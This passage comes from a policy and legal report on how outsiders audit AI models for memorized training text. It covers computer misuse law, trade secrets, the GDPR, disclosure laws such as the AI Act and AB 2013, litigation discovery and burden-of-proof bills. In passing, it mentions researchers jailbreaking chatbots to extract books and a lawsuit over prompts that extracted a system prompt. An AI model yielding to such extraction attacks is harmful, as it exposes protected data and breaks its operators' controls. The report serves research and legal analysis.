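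British law is stricter. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years, and the Act has no defence for research. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that permission to view some customer accounts did not extend to other accounts of the same kind. A prosecutor could argue by analogy that permission to chat with a model does not extend to its training text. That argument would be weak for a plain request that the chatbot answers, but stronger for a jailbreak, because the chatbot's refusal would help prove the team knew it lacked permission.

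In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a defence for security researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Depending on its wording, that defence might not cover an audit of training data, and the Justice Department's policy might not either.

According to the preamble to the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, breaching terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if the breach is the only reason the access was unauthorised. This position is closer to American law.

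### Trade secrets in training data

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, both from 2016, similarly define a trade secret as information that is secret, has value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The text of a published novel is not secret, but a full list of training texts might qualify even if every title on it is on sale, because both laws can protect a compilation whose contents are individually known. In its challenge to California's disclosure law, xAI argues partly that its datasets are trade secrets.

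A single title is much harder to protect as a trade secret. Competitors would gain little from learning that a company had trained on one famous novel. Courts may be reluctant to protect a secret whose value to the company is that it keeps the novelist from suing. If the chatbot continues the novel for any customer who asks, the company will struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the fact secret. An audit of ten thousand books could harm the company more, since it might reveal how the company selects and weights its data.

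Trade secret law does not protect a company against every way of discovering its secrets. Article 3 of the EU directive permits "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product made available to the public. It also permits testing a product that is lawfully in the tester's possession, if the tester has no legally valid duty to limit what they learn. A chatbot that anyone can sign up for arguably counts as a product made available to the public, though the company may object that it supplies a service, not a product.

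The effect of a contractual ban is unclear. As worded, the condition about a legally valid duty seems to apply only to products in the tester's possession, so a ban would not matter for a publicly available product. But the preamble states more generally that reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is allowed "except when otherwise contractually agreed", and adds that other laws can limit such agreements. If the 2019 copyright directive makes a ban on extraction unenforceable against a university, the ban should not count as a legally valid duty. A ban on jailbreaking is more likely to be enforceable, and the company could use it to argue that the team acquired the secret unlawfully.

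US law also excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret, but it counts breaching a duty to maintain secrecy as improper. Agreeing not to reverse engineer a chatbot is different from agreeing to keep its contents confidential. American courts have not settled whether breaking a promise not to reverse engineer makes the acquisition improper or only gives the company a contract claim.

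The scale of an audit may matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, although anyone could look up a single quote. The defendants competed with the company that owned the data. In 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, also sued a competitor, accusing it of using prompts to get at the chatbot's system prompt. The suit combined claims for trade secret theft, computer misuse, circumvention and breach of contract. A university that publishes a recall figure for one novel is not trying to build a competing product, so a company would have more trouble showing loss. The company could still ask a court to stop publication, and the 90 days' notice that Ahmed and colleagues gave would leave it time to do so.

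EU and US trade secret law both protect some disclosures. In the EU, courts must reject a trade secret claim if the defendant was exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, or revealed wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. A team that finds evidence of infringement could rely on both exceptions. The US protection is narrower because it covers only individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not cover a public research paper.

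### Personal data in extracted text

A chatbot's reply may contain information about real people. The researchers who got ChatGPT to output training data in 2023 found memorized personal information in about 17% of the outputs they tested. A novel about invented characters is less of a problem, though its acknowledgements usually name real people, while a memoir or newspaper article may be full of personal details. When extraction fails, the chatbot may make up claims about a living person, which can also be personal data.

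Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever decides why and how to process personal data is its controller and is responsible for handling it lawfully. An audit team becomes a controller when it saves a chatbot reply containing personal data, even if the AI company should never have had the data. If the team works for a university, the university is normally responsible. The GDPR usually doesn't apply to an American team testing an American chatbot, but it does apply to a collaborator in Munich who receives the team's transcripts.

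The GDPR makes several allowances for scientific research, provided that the researchers have safeguards such as collecting no more data than they need and replacing names with codes where possible. The most useful to an auditor are these:

- **Reuse.** Researchers may use data that somebody collected for another purpose, because the GDPR does not treat research as incompatible with the original purpose.
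- **Storage.** They may keep personal data for longer than other controllers, as long as they keep it only for research.
- **Notice.** They need not inform each person if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as it often would for names scattered through hundreds of replies. They must then protect those people in other ways, including by making information about the project public.
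- **Erasure.** They may refuse to delete data if deletion would seriously impair the research.

The team also needs a legal basis for processing the data, which none of these allowances provides. A public university can often rely on its public task, and other auditors can often rely on legitimate interests, which requires them to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. Data about health, religion, politics or sexuality needs a further justification, and the research ground for it depends on EU or national law. Member states must also reconcile data protection with journalism and academic expression, so a newspaper may have wider exemptions in some countries than in others.

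The research exception in copyright law lets the team keep transcripts indefinitely to verify its results, but the GDPR requires it to remove names it no longer needs. Removing them too early would break up matching passages and lower the recall figure, so the team should run the comparison first and then redact the personal details that have no bearing on the result. If it needs an unredacted copy as evidence, it can store that copy separately and limit access to very few people.

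### Whether the model itself holds personal data

An auditor who downloads an open-weight model may acquire personal data before prompting it. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, and that merely holding one is therefore not processing. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the Irish authority's request.

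The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use.

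The Board lists resistance to regurgitation of training data among the things authorities should examine when a developer claims its model is anonymous. An audit that recovers a real person's telephone number is evidence against that claim, even if the developer never meant the model to store the number. Extraction research therefore has a role in data protection much like its role in copyright after the Munich ruling.

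The same evidence can create duties for the auditor. If the model is not anonymous, a university that installs it is probably processing the personal data in its weights, and cannot easily find or delete one person's details there. The Board also expects an organisation that deploys somebody else's model to appropriately assess whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The Board was thinking mainly of businesses that put models into service, and it is uncertain how much checking it would expect from a laboratory that runs a model for a few weeks. A team that tests a hosted chatbot does not hold the weights, so its duties cover only the data it enters and saves.

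## How outsiders can check training data claims

An AI company might say "we did not train on this work", "we respected opt-outs" or "we used only licensed data". A memorization audit can sometimes prove such a claim false but can't prove it true, because the auditor sees only text that the model has memorized. To check the rest of the training data, outsiders need the company's records, which few people have a legal right to see.

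### Three claims and the evidence for them

A company's claim that it did not train on a particular work is the easiest training data claim to refute. If researchers recover only one passage of a novel from the company's model, the company could answer that it trained on a review that quoted the passage. It might also say that the passage came from synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, which could have memorized the novel and repeated it. Neither answer would be believable if the researchers had recovered long passages from most of the chapters.

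To confirm the claim, someone would have to search all the training data and check that the dataset was complete. The search is simple if the developer kept its data. Completeness is harder to check, because a verifier can't tell from a dataset alone whether it is the one that produced the model. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a partial solution. The developer would give the verifier the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training, and the verifier would rerun parts of the training to see whether the results matched. This requires the developer's full cooperation, so it would suit a regulator better than a university team.

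An outsider checking whether a company honored an opt-out needs to test text published after the opt-out. Suppose a news site blocked AI crawlers on 1 March. If a model reproduces an article from the previous year, the company may have collected it before the block. A long match with an article first published after 1 March would show that someone copied it after the opt-out, but the company might have found it on another site that had no opt-out. The news site's server logs can show which crawlers visited and when, if the crawlers identified themselves accurately.

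An owner can also plant evidence in advance by hiding invented sentences, called "copyright traps", in a text. Traces of them in a model suggest that it was trained on that text. In 2024 Matthieu Meeus and colleagues at Imperial College London tested such traps and found that existing methods failed to detect medium-length ones repeated 100 times. Longer traps repeated more often worked better, though the test still made many mistakes. A developer that removes repeated text before training would also remove many traps.

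A single unlicensed work in the training data refutes the claim "we used only licensed data". An audit can show that a book's text was in the data, but the book's owner then has to confirm that nobody licensed it. The owner may not know, because the author and several publishers can each hold some of the rights, and one of them may have signed a deal without telling the others. The text might also have come from an extract in a licensed newspaper archive.

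| Company's claim | What an audit can show | What else an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not train on this work" | That the claim is false, if long passages come back from across the work | To confirm it, a search of the complete training data |
| "We respected opt-outs" | That the data includes text first published after the opt-out | Where and when the company got its copy, and whether the opt-out was valid then |
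| "We used only licensed data" | That the data includes a particular work | The owners' licensing records or, to confirm the claim, all the company's contracts |

### What companies must publish

The EU's AI Act requires a company to publish a summary of a model's training data by the time it puts the model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list all large public datasets, the company's crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that scraped a million domains would therefore omit 900,000 of them, probably including most novelists' personal websites.

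Dataset names would help the imaginary team most. If a company listed Books3, the team could look up the novel there without prompting the chatbot. But the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries it read mentioned the data sources at issue in current AI lawsuits. Some companies, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers, which site owners need to interpret their server logs. The lab mostly graded the summaries C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness.

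It can be hard to tell which summary covers which model. The lab found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be lawful, because a modified version of an existing model needs a summary only of the data used to modify it. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 need no summary until August 2027, and Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might present new models as updates to old ones to keep this grace period. All four production models that Ahmed and colleagues tested came out before 2 August 2025.

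Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that transparency laws don't reveal the practices, standards and reasoning behind the datasets. This matters most for claims about opt-outs. A list of crawlers doesn't show whether the company rechecked a site's settings before each visit, or removed pages it got from someone else's dataset.

California's AB 2013 is more directly relevant to claims about licensing. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), developers must publish the sources or owners of their datasets, when they collected the data, whether they bought or licensed the datasets, and whether these include copyrighted material. The law covers systems released since 2022. But a company that licensed some datasets and scraped others can truthfully say so without revealing whether it licensed or scraped a particular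 novel. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's disclosure names broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users, and covers its systems together rather than individually.

xAI argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that it takes trade secrets without compensation. A district judge refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the duty to publish remains in force and the constitutional claims will remain open whichever side wins it.

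In defending AB 2013, California says that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. This argument helps the state in court but makes it harder to demand more detail later. One of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief in support of greater transparency, and Lawfare notes that the ruling may affect how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

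### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office can check more than the published summaries. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that refuses to provide information or access also risks a fine. In serious cases the Office can ask a company to withdraw a model. The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026 but not these powers.

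The AI Office prefers to begin with discussions, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. They included companies that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions. The Commission did not name the companies. No fine over training data had been reported by early December.

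Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if documents are not enough to show whether the company has complied. The Office can use the model's programming interface or ask for deeper access, including to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An academic appointed in this way could run a memorization audit without worrying that the company would close their account. But the results would go to the Office, which must protect trade secrets, so the academic might not be free to publish them.

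The Office is unlikely to order an evaluation over one novel. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the Commission will not audit the content of training data but can act on complaints or alerts from a panel of independent scientists. According to Mätzler, the Office now has online tools for complaints and whistleblowers. The team could try submitting its results, especially if the model reproduces text from books and the company's summary lists no source for books. A whistleblower who has worked with the data could tell the Office much more.

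### What litigants can inspect

A copyright lawsuit can let outsiders search the training data itself. In the United States, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through a process called discovery. A copyright owner doesn't have to audit the model before suing, but text extracted from it makes it harder for the company to argue that the complaint is guesswork.

In *The New York Times*' case, OpenAI gave the newspaper's lawyers and experts two virtual machines to search its training datasets. The *Times* and the *Daily News*, which was also suing, had spent more than 150 hours searching by November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folder structure. The newspapers said that without these, they could not use the files to determine where OpenAI had used their articles. In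 a parallel case brought by authors, inspectors had to work without phones in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection.

An inspection can find a book that the model never memorized, and the company's records can show where the book came from. In *Bartz*, the evidence showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, which extraction could not have revealed.

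However, courts usually let only lawyers and experts see the confidential material that inspectors find, and the public learns only what appears in rulings and unsealed filings. Even litigants in other cases may not see it. A group of music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in October 2023, but said they learned of its pirated downloads from the *Bartz* ruling in June 2025. The judge in their case refused to let them add a piracy claim so late, and they filed a second lawsuit in January 2026.

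Inspectors also depend on the company to show them the right data. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, Meta told copyright plaintiffs that it had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me". If the plaintiffs audited the model and extracted a long passage that had appeared only in an issue Meta had not listed, they would have good evidence that the list was incomplete.

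Discovery can also show how often ordinary users receive copied text, which an auditor who deliberately prompts for a book can't measure. Judges have ordered Anthropic to give the music publishers a sample of five million exchanges with Claude, and OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

European courts generally order less disclosure. Under Article 6 of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, a claimant must first present reasonably available evidence that supports the claim and specify the evidence it wants from the other side. An extracted chapter could meet the first requirement. Szpunar noted that Like Company had no such evidence of training.

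| Route | Who can start it | What they see | Who may learn the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Anyone with an account or the weights | Memorized text | Everyone, though the team may have to withhold transcripts |
| EU training summary | The company must publish it | Large datasets and main domains | Everyone |
| AI Office investigation | The AI Office, sometimes after a complaint | Company documents and the model | The AI Office, subject to confidentiality |
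| California's AB 2013 | The company must publish the disclosure | General facts about datasets | Everyone |
| Court-ordered inspection | A party to a lawsuit | Training data and company records | Mostly lawyers and experts |

A university team can start only the first of these methods on its own, but it can still combine them, for instance by extracting text that the company's summary doesn't cover.

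### Proposals to shift the burden of proof

Some legislators want companies to have to prove that they did not use a work once there is reason to think they did. French senators led by Laure Darcos introduced such a bill in December 2025. Courts would presume, "unless proven otherwise" (as translated in CEPIC's *Presumption of use, or how to deal with ‘unfair use’?*, 2026), that a provider had used a protected work if some indication made this likely. That indication could come from the system's output, and a long extracted passage would be an obvious example.

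France's Conseil d'État, which advises on legislation, gave the bill a generally favourable opinion on 19 March 2026 (Szczepanski, 2026, *Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works*). The Senate passed it unanimously on 8 April, but it then stalled in the National Assembly, where group leaders left it off the June agenda (ActuIA, *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly*). A coalition of 81 cultural and media organizations has asked the Assembly to schedule a debate (Music Business Worldwide, *A bill in France would force AI firms to prove they didn’t*). The Assembly does not appear to have held one by early December.

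In a non-binding resolution in March 2026, the European Parliament asked for a similar presumption against companies that fail to meet their transparency duties. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, and it does not appear to have proposed a presumption so far.

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) counts a presumption of use among the major barriers to training data and prefers the EU's opt-out system. He argues that copyright owners would still be protected under more permissive rules because copyright also applies to a model's outputs. This is a good reason to let outsiders test those outputs.

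A presumption that is too easy to trigger could also be unfair to companies. Liu and colleagues' method found five-word matches even in outputs written for unrelated books. If such matches were enough, a company could face a presumption for almost any novel. Researchers' usual 37-word minimum would be a better starting point. A company that kept its training data could rebut the presumption by searching the data and showing that the novel was missing. But a small firm that built its product on someone else's model might have no data to search.

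Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) describes the French bill as a change to the rules of evidence that creates no new intellectual property right. The bill would not make training unlawful. A company presumed to have used a novel could still rely on the general text and data mining exception, so the two sides would then argue about opt-outs and lawful access.

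In the United States, the TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer if they believed in good faith that it had trained on their works. They could get the subpoena from a federal court without first filing a lawsuit. The developer would have to provide copies or records that identify the owner's works in its training data. If it did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the works. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

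Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office, told a Senate subcommittee in May that letting copyright owners know when developers use their works is a "critically important goal." She also called the TRAIN Act a creative alternative to other disclosure models. ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026) adds that ARL has not explicitly opposed the bill, although it considers other disclosure bills unworkable for libraries.

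Another approach, California's AB 412, would require developers to identify and disclose the copyrighted works they train on. In a June 2026 Techdirt post opposing the bill, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that no machine-readable list of copyrighted works exists, that ownership information online is often missing or wrong, and that the burden would entrench the largest companies. His objection has less force against the TRAIN Act, because searching for a text that an owner supplies is much easier than finding the owner of every text. Thousands of subpoenas could still overwhelm a small developer.

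The TRAIN Act would do little for researchers on their own, since only copyright owners and people acting for them could request a subpoena. A team testing whether a model was trained on a novel would need the novelist's help to get one. The team could help the novelist in turn, because a passage extracted from the model would give the novelist a solid reason to believe that the developer had used the book.

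### What legal uncertainty has done to research

No AI company appears to have sued an academic over a memorization audit. Much of the concern about legal risk is therefore about what companies could do, or about projects that nobody started. Such projects are hard to count, and the researchers who sought a section 1201 exemption in 2024 could not name any.

Research on social media provides better evidence. X sued two non-profits that had scraped posts to study hate speech. The trial court dismissed its claims, and the appeal judges seemed sceptical too, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One judge doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information, a point that would also help a team that published an accurate recall figure. In a 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research for Reuters, academics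 reported cancelling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies of X. X had also restricted access to its data, so the lawsuit was not the only cause. Nobody appears to have run a similar survey of memorization researchers.

There is little sign so far that legal risk is leading researchers to test only open-weight models, where no company can close their account. Such a shift would leave the most widely used chatbots with the least outside scrutiny. Open-weight models have always been easier to study, and both Ahmed and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested production models in 2025 and 2026. In Germany, the law may even encourage researchers to test hosted models, because the Munich ruling makes downloading a model that has memorized books legally riskier than prompting a hosted one.

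Companies can end an audit by closing the auditor's account, as Midjourney did to Reid Southen. No AI company is publicly known to have banned academics for extracting books, and Ahmed and colleagues completed their tests, including the jailbreaks.

Nobody can now repeat the Claude 3.7 Sonnet audit through Anthropic's app, because the company has withdrawn the model. Companies routinely replace models for commercial reasons, and nothing suggests that Anthropic withdrew this one to avoid further tests. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so a court or the AI Office could order a test of an old model even though ordinary outsiders could no longer run one.

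The demand for evidence in lawsuits has had a more visible effect. Cooper published the critique of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* partly because plaintiffs hoped to cite that paper. Cooper also believes a growing share of research on memorization and copyright comes from people with a personal stake in the cases, but gives no figures. Both sides in *Kadrey* relied on experts who ran extraction tests.

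Cooper accepts that courts need researchers to serve as experts. But researchers may choose methods that suit one side, or readers may suspect them of it even when they haven't. Cooper considers disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest the bare minimum. A team could also publish its prompts and its threshold for a match before it starts, which would make it harder to adjust them to please a client.

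Cooper, who co-wrote both of the main studies of book extraction, is stepping back from new work in the field. Cooper cites the time spent correcting other people's misconceptions and the influence of litigation and money, not a fear of being sued.
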